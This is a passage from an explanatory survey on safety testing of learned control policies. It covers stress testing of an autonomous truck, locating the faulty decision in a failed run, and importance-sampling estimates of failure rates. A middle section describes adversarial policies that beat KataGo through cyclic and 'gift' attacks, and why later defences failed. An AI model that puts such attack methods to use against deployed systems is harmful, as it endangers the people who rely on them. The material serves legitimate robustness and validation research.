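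The adversary also settled on one general pattern of errors. To cause a crash, it had to shift the perceived vehicle to the left, but it first shifted it to the right, which did not help. Under this noise model the most probable error is zero, so the adversary would have received a higher reward by adding no error at those moments. The pattern therefore caused crashes reliably but was not the most likely way to crash the truck. It still worked in slightly different traffic. When the researchers moved the merging point by 5 metres in either direction, all 200 runs ended in a collision.

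Warner and colleagues then sorted 300 of the crashes into groups. They first used principal component analysis to find a few basic patterns whose combinations account for much of the variation in the crashes' errors. This reduced each crash to a short list of numbers recording how much of each pattern its errors contain. A clustering algorithm divided these lists into three groups, and the researchers converted the centre of each group back into a sequence of errors. When they replayed these three typical sequences, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. They also found that errors just before the collision mattered most, and that errors along the road varied much more than sideways ones.

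This gives a developer three concrete cases to study instead of 300 recordings. But all 300 crashes came from one adversary, which had already collapsed onto one general pattern. The three groups are variations on that pattern, and the truck may well fail in other ways. The first three patterns also accounted for only 40% of the variation in errors along the road, so the summary leaves out much of how even these crashes differed.

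Warner and colleagues asked whether the truck could have stopped in the crashes found by diffusion sampling. Nine of the 300 runs ended in a collision, and ten more came within 1.5 seconds of one. In four of the collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which is more than its brakes can do. The researchers count these four as unavoidable and the other five as failures of the planner.

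The five planner failures are the more useful finding, since better software could have prevented them with the same brakes. A planner that reacted earlier might also have prevented some of the four failures called "unavoidable". On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds much earlier, 2.24 seconds before impact. To check whether a failure was avoidable, an auditor has to look back through the run for the last state from which the truck could still have escaped.

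### How much does diffusion sampling miss?

Random testing found no collisions for the truck, so Warner and colleagues had no set of known failures to measure coverage against. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, built such a set for a simpler simulated car at a crossroads. They set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures, then spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting at least 1,000 collisions for each direction a second car could come from. They then trained a separate diffusion model for each direction.

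| Direction of the second car | Collision rate in random testing | Generated runs that collide | Known failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 90% |

Collisions were rarest when the second car came from the south, where random testing needed 707 million runs. The cross-entropy method, an older search that fits a bell curve to the worst runs, found no collisions in this case. The diffusion model produced a collision in one of every five runs and covered 80% of the known failures. According to Wang and colleagues, the failures it missed include some very rare paths in which the cars steer abnormally after they hit each other. Missing those would matter little to a developer. The results are more worrying when the second car came from the west, because the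 diffusion model missed more than half of the known failures, although it still covered more than the cross-entropy method did.

Even these coverage figures are probably too favourable. The reference set for each direction contains between 1,000 and 1,900 collisions, so a kind of failure that makes up one in 10,000 of all collisions will most likely be absent from it. Missing that kind of failure then doesn't lower the model's measured coverage. If such failures are much more severe than the rest, an auditor would want to find them most.

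### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Some policies face opponents who, unlike sensor noise, are trying to make them fail. The clearest evidence about such policies comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture the other side's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. Before each move, it also searches possible continuations, and users can set how many positions it examines (called visits).

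Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it planned ahead. Predicting replies this way required the attackers to run the network on positions of their choice, but not to see its weights. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

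The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained again. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits and no patch, KataGo still lost 72% of its games.

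The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer explains that cyclic groups rarely arise in self-play, so the program has too little data to learn them well. Cyclic groups are therefore rare catastrophic states for KataGo.

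KataGo's developer and other researchers have since tried to remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of additional training by attacking the improved programs with new adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
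| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

After training on the practice positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues could retrain that adversary to win again with a small fraction of the computation that the defence had taken. Humans would deal with the new rings as easily as the old ones. A new kind of attack, the gift attack, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rarely relevant rule then forbids it to recapture.

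The nine-round defence did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, according to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design, but cyclic attacks beat that program too.

According to KataGo's developer, the defences generalise poorly because cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and many other details, which makes the number of combinations huge. Once an adversary has found one winning variant, its training does not push it to find others. The search collapses onto a single variant, as it did in stress testing, so a developer who repairs each attack in turn removes only one variant at a time.

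No defence that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood a newly trained adversary. Researchers have continued to work on the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, for example, proposes mixing old and new components, partly to handle circular patterns. Showing that a later version is safe would require a new attack on that version, because beating the old adversaries has been weak evidence of safety.

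Strong ordinary play does not rule out failures that an adversarial search can find. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start in every game. Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of winning consistently even with that advantage. The cyclic adversary, which loses to amateurs, beat earlier versions of KataGo without a head start.

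### Are the failures realistic?

An adversary free to choose every disturbance may find crashes that no real vehicle would ever have. Developers could then waste months trying to prevent them, or make the policy worse in ordinary conditions. With the truck, stress testing caused a collision in nearly every run, but it used errors far less probable than ordinary noise, even though its reward included their probability.

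The usual reply is to build likelihood into the search more tightly. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, start from a diffusion model p(z) of plausible scenarios and shift it towards failure:

p_β(z) = p(z) · exp(β·S(z)) / Z.

S(z) is a score that should be higher for scenarios closer to failure, β sets the strength of the shift, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 is a failure with a score of 1 and all the others score 0. With β = 7, each failure becomes e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely relative to the rest, so about 52% of the samples are failures. Failures with the same score keep their relative frequencies, so common ones still appear more often than rare ones. Khandait and colleagues prove that no other distribution reaches the same average score while staying closer to the original,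 by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Because the shift follows a known formula, a tester can in principle undo it with importance weights to estimate the true failure rate. The shift helps only if the score tends to rank failures above harmless scenarios.

All these methods depend on the tester's model of what is likely, and a convenient model can be badly wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. Over 200 steps, independent errors largely cancel out, and the chance that they average at least half a standard deviation in a given direction is less than one in a trillion. But a sensor mounted slightly crooked produces such an offset in every run. In Delecki and colleagues' experiments, the lander's failures came from nearly constant offsets in its perceived position and tilt. A search that assumes independent errors would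 treat these offsets as extremely unlikely, although they could be among the first faults to appear in a real craft.

Warner and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating their noise model as a safety requirement instead of a description of a real sensor. If the truck crashes under errors that the requirement allows, the developer has to improve the planner or demand a better sensor. But a bell curve has no maximum error, so the requirement has to state how improbable a sequence of errors must be before the developer can ignore it.

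An opponent in a game chooses moves on purpose, so the probability of those moves under random play doesn't determine whether an attack is realistic. That depends on how much effort the attack takes to find and whether others can repeat it. The cyclic attack is realistic by this standard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that human experts learned it and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

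*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht et al., 2019) describes a search that constructs dangerous states directly. Rupprecht and colleagues train a generator to produce images of an agent's environment, then adjust its inputs to find situations of interest, such as those in which a very low reward is possible or only one action is acceptable. They train the generator to preserve the details the agent responds to, so that it doesn't just produce images that fool the network. In tests on Atari games and a driving simulator, the method efficiently found weaknesses in the agents' behaviour. But an image can look normal and still show a state that no episode reaches. This problem is easier to address with stress testing and diffusion sampling, which supply the whole sequence of disturbances that led to the failure, so the tester can at least calculate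 how probable that sequence is under a stated model.

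## Which state in a failed run was the dangerous one?

A recording of a crash contains every decision the policy made before it, and most of them were harmless. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, gives the example of a car that stops at 17 red lights and then drives too fast. The decisions just before the impact often don't matter either, because by then nothing can prevent it. To repair the policy, a developer has to find the decision after which the crash could no longer be avoided.

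### Safe states, faults and lost states

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a state safe if some policy could guarantee to avoid failure from there, whatever chance events follow. All other states are unsafe. A fault is a decision the policy takes in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. The failure itself, such as a car crash, may come much later.

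Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a barrier, with no room to swerve. Its brakes can slow it by 7 m/s every second, so it needs v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. The policy chooses an action every half second, and each time it chooses to keep the car's speed constant.

| Time to impact | Distance | If the car brakes fully now | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 105 m | stops with 41 m to spare | safe state, harmless decision |
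| 3.0 s | 90 m | stops with 26 m to spare | safe state, harmless decision |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | stops with 11 m to spare | safe state, faulty decision |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | needs 4 m more | already lost |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | needs 49 m more | already lost |
| 0 s | 0 m | – | failure |

The fault is the decision to hold speed at 75 metres, but this policy crashes from every state in the table, including the first. Jain and colleagues call a state a bug if it is safe and the policy can still fail from it. If a car accelerates into a wall, its state at a corner 27 steps earlier can also be a bug, even if it took the corner perfectly. To locate the fault, an auditor needs to know what a different policy could have done, not just whether this one still crashes when restarted from earlier states.

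Where the fault occurs also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. Full braking from 60 metres would reduce the speed at impact to about 8 m/s. If only impacts above 10 m/s count as failures, the state at 60 metres is still safe, and the fault is the decision to hold speed there.

Changing the one faulty decision would not save this car. It takes more than four seconds to stop, so the policy would have to choose braking at nine decisions in a row. Jain and colleagues measure the number of changes with a radius r, the largest number of decisions in any run on which the alternative policy may differ from the original. If r = 1 is enough, the developer can repair the policy's behaviour from that state with a single change.

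### Searching backwards from the crash

Jain and colleagues first find a failing run, using a search that steers chance events towards failure. They then work through it in reverse:

1. Take the last state before the failure and check whether any policy could guarantee safety from there.
2. If the state is safe, check whether the policy's action can lead to an unsafe state. If it can, report a fault.
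3. Store what the check has established, move one state back and repeat until the start of the run.

The search continues past the first fault it finds, because a run can return to a safe state by luck. For example, an oncoming driver may brake in time, and the policy may then make a second faulty decision.

TarjanSafe was the best algorithm tested for checking whether a state is safe. It tries an action and follows each possible outcome. If any outcome leads to an unsafe state, it tries another action, and if no action is left, it marks the state as unsafe. A route that loops forever without a failure counts as safe.

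Working backwards saves time because the possible futures of an early state often pass through later ones. Once the algorithm has found that the car cannot avoid a crash from 60 metres, it can reject holding speed at 75 metres without following that route to the crash.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, measured how much time such stored results can save. Their method repairs a controller that has failed a formal safety check by stepping back from the violation until it finds a safe alternative. In one test, on a cruise controller that must not hit the vehicle ahead, checking and repairing took an average of 163 seconds without stored lost states, 29 seconds when the program stored them as it found them, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact set at the start.

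Jain and colleagues tested fault analysis on 13 kinds of planning and control task, such as balancing a pole or driving a truck along a line without overrunning either end. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs. Almost all of these runs had exactly one fault, so a developer can examine a single decision instead of a whole recording.

The other 14% may still contain faults. If a task has a safe policy, every failing run must contain a fault, because it starts in a safe state and ends in an unsafe one. Cascioli and colleagues used the same benchmarks and report that 12 of the 13 tasks have a safe policy. If no fault was reported for a failing run in those 12 tasks, the search was incomplete, for example because it ran out of time or memory.

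Cascioli and colleagues also used the faults to repair policies made of decision trees. They changed each policy as little as possible while forcing it to act differently in the faulty states, then searched for new faults and repeated the process. With very few exceptions, this substantially reduced the share of starting states from which the policy could fail, and the policy still reached its goal at least as often.

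### Proving that there was a way out

An auditor can prove that a failure was avoidable by finding one safe alternative, but proving that it was unavoidable requires ruling out every alternative. Confirming that a decision was at fault takes both kinds of proof, because the state before the decision must be safe and a state after it must be unsafe. Most checks in Jain and colleagues' tests took a fraction of a second, but some proofs that a state was unsafe were very hard.

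TarjanSafe can also be extremely slow on small problems. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a family of tasks in which TarjanSafe has to follow every path separately. With 82 states, there are 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. Schmalz and Jain also tried working backwards from all the failure states through the whole model. This handles each transition only about once, but there were so many failure states that the program ran out of memory.

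Their new algorithm, iPI, starts with a guess at a safe policy. Whenever it proves a state unsafe, it records this and revises the guess to avoid that state. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and it settled almost all the test states within a second.

These algorithms all need a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, but an ordinary driving simulator returns only one outcome at a time. Even with a perfect model, an exact answer may be impossible to compute. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

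Looking for a single example of a better outcome takes less computation. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a second agent, the challenger, on the records of earlier safety tests and then runs both agents from the same starting states. It looks for cases where the challenger earns more reward, but an auditor could compare crashes instead. If the challenger survives from a state where the original agent crashes, the crash was avoidable. If both crash, it may still have been avoidable.

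This argument works because He and colleagues assume that the same actions always have the same results. If chance affects the results, the challenger may have been lucky. Replaying the same chance events doesn't solve the problem, because the challenger may then benefit from hindsight. For example, a car could avoid a collision by moving left just before another vehicle swerves right, but no driver could have known to do that.

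Researchers who test driving software often use simpler rules. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collision scenarios, counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly beforehand, the car had either 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. In one setup, 40% of collisions met this rule with the simulator's built-in driver and 84% with a learned one. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal driver acting about two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents its method generated. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead requires both the camera and the laser scanner to have detected the other vehicle for at least 90% of the last three seconds.

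These rules can give different results for the same crash. Suppose fog hides the barrier in the earlier example until the car is 50 metres away. When the car was 75 metres away, it still had enough space to stop, so the crash was avoidable by the space rule. But the sensors detected the barrier for less than two seconds, so the crash was unavoidable by the detection rule. Most people would say the mistake was driving into fog at 30 m/s. Fault analysis would find that mistake only if it considered alternative policies limited to what the car's sensors could detect, but Jain and colleagues assume that the policy can observe the full state.

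### Starting tests just before the point of no return

An auditor can also look for dangerous states before the policy has failed. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that play Super Mario Bros. Its program first solves a level by depth-first search, without using the agent. It tries one action after another, and when Mario dies, it returns to an earlier state and tries a different action. Since actions can have random results, it repeats each one. If the rarest result has a probability of 10%, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it.

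The search ends with a reference run that completes the level. Some states on this run are backtracking points, where the search first took a route that led only to death and then found one that succeeded. Tappler and colleagues call these boundary states. Formally, failure is not yet certain in a boundary state, but some action can lead to a state where it is certain under any policy. Jain and colleagues use a stricter standard. They call a state unsafe if even the best policy would crash from it once in 100 runs, although failure there isn't certain.

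To test an agent, the program replays the reference run up to a boundary state, or slightly before or after it, and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The reference run continues to the goal from each of these points, so failure is avoidable. Tappler and colleagues avoid starting in lost states because the agent would fail there whatever it had learned.

The agent with the most available actions failed in about 38% of tests that started exactly at boundary states. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary exposed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

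These percentages don't measure how often an agent fails in normal play, since it may rarely or never reach the tested states by itself. The search also used only the two moves to the right, so an agent with more moves might escape a state that was a dead end for the search. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the search can take a lot of computation on hard tasks and may not find any boundary states.

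Two later papers by members of the same research group develop the idea. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues) uses test data to repair the agent. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with a calculation on a model of the environment. For each action in a state, it computes the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve afterwards. The state's importance is the difference between these probabilities for its best and worst actions, so it comes from the model rather than the agent's Q-values.

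In the barrier example, braking at 75 metres gives a probability of 1 of avoiding a crash and holding speed gives 0, so the importance of that state is 1. At 60 metres both actions give 0, and at 90 metres both give 1, so both states have an importance of 0. The program looks up the policy's action in the most important states, fixes those choices in the model and repeats the calculation. Once it has recorded that the policy holds speed at 75 metres, the state at 90 metres becomes important, because holding speed there now leads to a crash. The program thus works backwards from the fault to the other states from which this policy fails.

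### When every failure counts against the policy

Pranger and colleagues tested policies for a drone that must have at least a 95% probability of avoiding buildings in gusty wind. Their model has 25,517 states. At the second-highest noise level, the policy fell short in only 15 states where a better one could have met the requirement. At the highest level, there were 775.

Random testing at the second-highest level recorded an average of 613 failures, but with the number of tests allowed, random starts would land in the 15 repairable states about 30 times at most. So most of the failures must have come from states where no policy could meet the requirement, or from bad luck in states where the policy did meet it. A developer who treated all 613 as policy mistakes would spend most of their time on cases that retraining can't fix.

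Retraining on such cases could even make the policy worse. Suppose the car in the earlier example brakes at 60 metres and still hits the barrier. A training method that penalises the last few actions would discourage braking, although braking was the best way to reduce the damage.

Some driving researchers try to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, found that some methods treated any collision as critical while others checked whether it was avoidable. For example, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues designed a search for accidents that a better planner would have avoided (*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, 2020).

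A policy can also choose the right action but the machine fails to carry it out, for example when the brakes don't respond. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) call this kind of malfunction a "fault". They recorded thousands of runs in seven standard environments, in which the executed action sometimes differed from the one the policy had chosen. An auditor who has only the sequence of states could easily mistake such a malfunction for a bad decision. Comparing the logged commands with what the machine did would help tell the two apart.

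The strict definition of a safe state can also exclude decisions that should count as faults. On an icy road, no policy can guarantee avoiding a crash, so every state is unsafe and even running a red light doesn't count as a fault. Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable probability of failure instead. A decision would then be a fault if no policy could keep the risk below that limit afterwards. They leave the search for such faults to future work, though Pranger and colleagues already use probabilities this way in their calculation, for models small enough for it to be feasible.

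An "unavoidable" label, like the one Warner and colleagues gave to four truck collisions, applies only to the moment the auditor checked. An earlier action might still have prevented the crash. Failures that no action by the policy could have prevented still belong in the overall failure rate, since they also injure people. To prevent them, the developer has to change something other than the policy, such as the brakes, the sensors or the roads where the vehicle may drive.

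## How is the probability of failure estimated from a biased search?

An auditor can estimate the failure rate from a biased search if they know how much more often each condition came up in the search than it does in operation. Suppose one run in 1,000 starts on a very tight bend in operation, and one in 10 does in the test. Each test crash on such a bend then counts as a hundredth of a crash. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

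Let u(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the test. The weight of a run from x is w(x) = u(x)/q(x). After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. A test run starts from x with probability q(x), fails with probability f(x) and then adds w(x) to the sum. Its average contribution is therefore

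Σₓ q(x) · f(x) · u(x)/q(x) = Σₓ u(x) · f(x) = p.

Since q cancels, the estimate is right on average whichever conditions the tester favours, as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being tested. The choice of q determines how widely the estimates scatter around p.

### Why the square root?

It seems natural to choose each start in proportion to its share of the real failures, u(x) · f(x). If the start alone decided the outcome, this would be perfect. Every test run would fail, every failure would have the weight p, and a single run would give the exact answer. (The tester would need to know p already to set up such a test.)

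Usually, though, the tester controls the start but not the chance events that follow. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, and Uesato and colleagues show that the best choice is then

q(x) ∝ u(x) · √f(x).

The proof takes two lines. The variance of one run's contribution is Σ u²f/q − p², and only the first term depends on q. Because the values of q add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

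(Σ u√f)² ≤ (Σ u²f/q) · (Σ q) = Σ u²f/q,

and the two sides are equal exactly when q is proportional to u√f. The variance that remains is (Σ u√f)² − p², which is above zero whenever chance affects the outcome.

If no start is perfectly safe, putting q = u·f/p into the same formula makes the first term equal to p, the same as under random testing. Sampling starts in proportion to risk therefore produces far more failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate any more precisely. Such a test rarely samples the safer starts, so a failure from one of them has a very large weight and makes the estimate jump.

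### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two kinds of start, and the tester knows the risk of each.

| Start | Share in operation | Chance of failure | Share in the best test | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 1.1 |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 0.011 |

The true failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000, so random testing finds a failure about once every 91,000 runs. The best test finds one about once every 1,100 runs because it uses hard starting conditions 91 times as often.

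The gain in precision is much smaller. A standard error of 10% takes about 9.1 million random runs or 1 million guided ones. The guided test needs only nine times fewer runs, even though failures are 83 times as frequent in it, because 9% of the real failures come from ordinary starts. Even in the best test, one of those occurs only once in 1.1 million runs. A rough estimate takes far fewer runs. In 50,000 guided runs, the tester would see about 45 failures from hard starts and would usually estimate a rate of around 1.0 in 100,000, which is only 9% too low.

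### Estimating the risk of real agents

In practice the tester doesn't know f(x), so Uesato and colleagues replaced it with the output of their failure predictor, which was trained on earlier versions of the agent. Their method draws a start from the operating distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x). If it rejects the start, it draws another. It then runs the agent from the start it kept, and if the agent fails, it adds 1/√f(x) to a running total. At the end it divides the total by the number of runs and multiplies by the average of √f over many random starts, which it can compute without running the agent from them.

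As in the search for a first failure, a predictor that overestimates every risk tenfold does no harm. The running total shrinks by a factor of √10 and the average grows by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

The researchers counted how many runs each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the driving agent, the guided method needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. The guided method therefore reduced the number of runs by factors of about 15 and 34, but the same predictor had sped up the search for a first failure by factors of 198 and 3,100. As in the worked example, estimation gains less than search because the tester has to sample every important kind of failure.

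Uesato and colleagues ran 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid to get the true failure rates. The guided estimates agreed with these rates, so the predictor can't have missed a large share of these agents' failures. An auditor who could run that many random episodes would have little need for a predictor.

They also used the method to choose the most reliable of the 50 humanoid versions. With random testing, 36 versions still had not failed after 500,000 episodes, so the tester could only pick among them at random. Guided testing soon revealed failures in the weak versions, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the random choice. That factor is approximate because two versions never failed in the 160,000 runs used to measure their reliability, and the researchers gave them a failure rate of one in 160,000.

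Choosing the version with the lowest estimated probability of failure can favour a version whose failures the predictor can't recognise, because its estimate will be too low. A fresh estimate with the same predictor won't correct this.

### A region that the predictor misses

Suppose the policy in the worked example also fails from half the starts in a region that makes up 0.01% of all starts, but the predictor scores the starts in that region as ordinary. The true failure rate is then 6.1 in 100,000 instead of 1.1.

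The estimate is right on average, but hardly any individual test comes close to the true rate. In 5,000 guided runs, the tester has about an 80% chance of seeing no failure from the hidden region. They will then probably see about five failures from hard starts and estimate a rate of 1.1 in 100,000. The standard error calculated from those runs is about 0.5 in 100,000, so the true rate is ten standard errors above the estimate. In the other 20% of tests, a single failure from the hidden region has a weight of 1.1 and raises the estimate to about 23 in 100,000, nearly four times the true rate.

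*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact condition for such estimates to become reliable as failures get rarer. The number of runs must be much larger than the weight of a failure typical of normal operation divided by the true failure rate. Without the hidden region, a typical failure comes from a hard start and this ratio is 0.011/0.000011 = 1,000, so 5,000 runs are enough for a rough estimate. With the hidden region, which causes 82% of all failures, the ratio is 1.1/0.000061, or about 18,000. The tester can't calculate this ratio in advance because it requires the true failure rate.

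The error can be much worse if the test almost never reaches one of the failure regions. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a system that fails when a bell-curve input is either too high or too low, while the tester knows only about the high side. If the limits are, for example, 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below, the true failure rate is 138 in 100,000, almost all of it on the low side. A tester who centres the test inputs on the upper limit reaches the lower one about once in 780 billion runs. The estimate settles at 3.2 in 100,000, and the paper proves that its measured error will very probably look acceptable.

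Language-model researchers have run into the same problem, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. It can also occur when software designs the test. In a 40-dimensional benchmark in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), the true rate was 3.15 in 100,000, and one automatically fitted test gave an estimate 60 times too low. The same fitting method gave estimates of zero on two other benchmarks.

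Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the region too large, so the bound is too high but still valid. The bound is guaranteed only if making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for a braking system given shorter and shorter distances, but a neural policy may well fail on a moderate bend and handle a tighter one.

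Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates the risk of some starts, but they argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher scores to starts unlike any in the training log. This helps with unfamiliar starts, but not with a hidden region that closely resembles starts the agent had handled safely.

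### Running both estimators

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided test. The auditor uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. At worst, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once random testing has found enough failures, it can converge faster than importance sampling with the best-fitting bell curve, which may be another reason to prefer its estimate.

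A defensive mixture draws each run from the guided distribution with probability α and from the operating distribution otherwise. This keeps q(x) at or above (1 − α) · u(x), so no importance weight u(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/(1 − α). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to estimate rare errors of language models.

In Arief and colleagues' example, the mixture works very well. If half the runs follow the operating distribution, the first failure on the low side appears after about 1,500 runs on average. The mixture helps little with the hidden region, because the guided test already visits it 91% as often as random testing does. Even 5,000 runs of each kind would leave a 62% chance of seeing no failure there. The mixture keeps the guided test from being much slower than random testing at finding a region, but random testing may also be too slow.

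### Weights for disturbances during a run

If the tester also chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors, each step of the run contributes a factor to the weight:

w = Πₜ u(xₜ | sₜ)/q(xₜ | sₜ),

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state. Over a long run, small changes multiply. Suppose the tester shifts every sensor error by a quarter of its standard deviation for 200 steps. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 3.5, so a run one standard deviation above the middle has 34 times the weight of a run in the middle. A few runs can dominate the estimate.

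*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a network to choose the disturbance distribution from the current state. On an inverted pendulum, the network learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found falls on both sides. On four simulated systems, the method estimated failure rates more accurately than random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling.

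*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used weights of this kind to compare a four-legged robot's controller before and after extra training on risky terrain. Based on about 120,000 simulated runs of each version, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. The same number of random runs would have produced about 43 failures of the old controller. In the guided runs, the old controller failed and the new one succeeded in 681 cases, and the reverse happened in 335.

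They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, and estimated from 50 guided trials that training cut its failure rate from 11.2% to 3.7%. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard formula, these trials counted as only about 12 equally weighted ones. The same risk model had also selected the training cases and decided when the newly trained policy should take over from the old one. If that model cannot detect some kind of failure, the training, the takeover rule and the test will probably all miss it.

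### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

The usual error bars rely on the variance seen in the test, which can be far too small when the important failures haven't appeared. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that also allows for large weights the test hasn't yet produced. With probability at least 1 − β, the true rate is no higher than

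p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight, which a defensive mixture keeps small. The bound holds no matter how poor the predictor is.

For the policy with the hidden region, suppose 5,000 guided runs have produced five failures, all from hard starts. With W = 1.1 and 95% confidence, the first two terms add up to about 2.4 in 100,000 and the last is 189 in 100,000. The bound covers the true rate of 6.1 in 100,000, but it is about three times as high as the 3/n bound of 60 in 100,000 from 5,000 random runs without a failure. Reducing the last term to 1 in 100,000 would take about 950,000 runs.

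Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on more common failures, such as a simulated quadrotor breaking its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing. This is an improvement, but random testing also works well at this failure rate.

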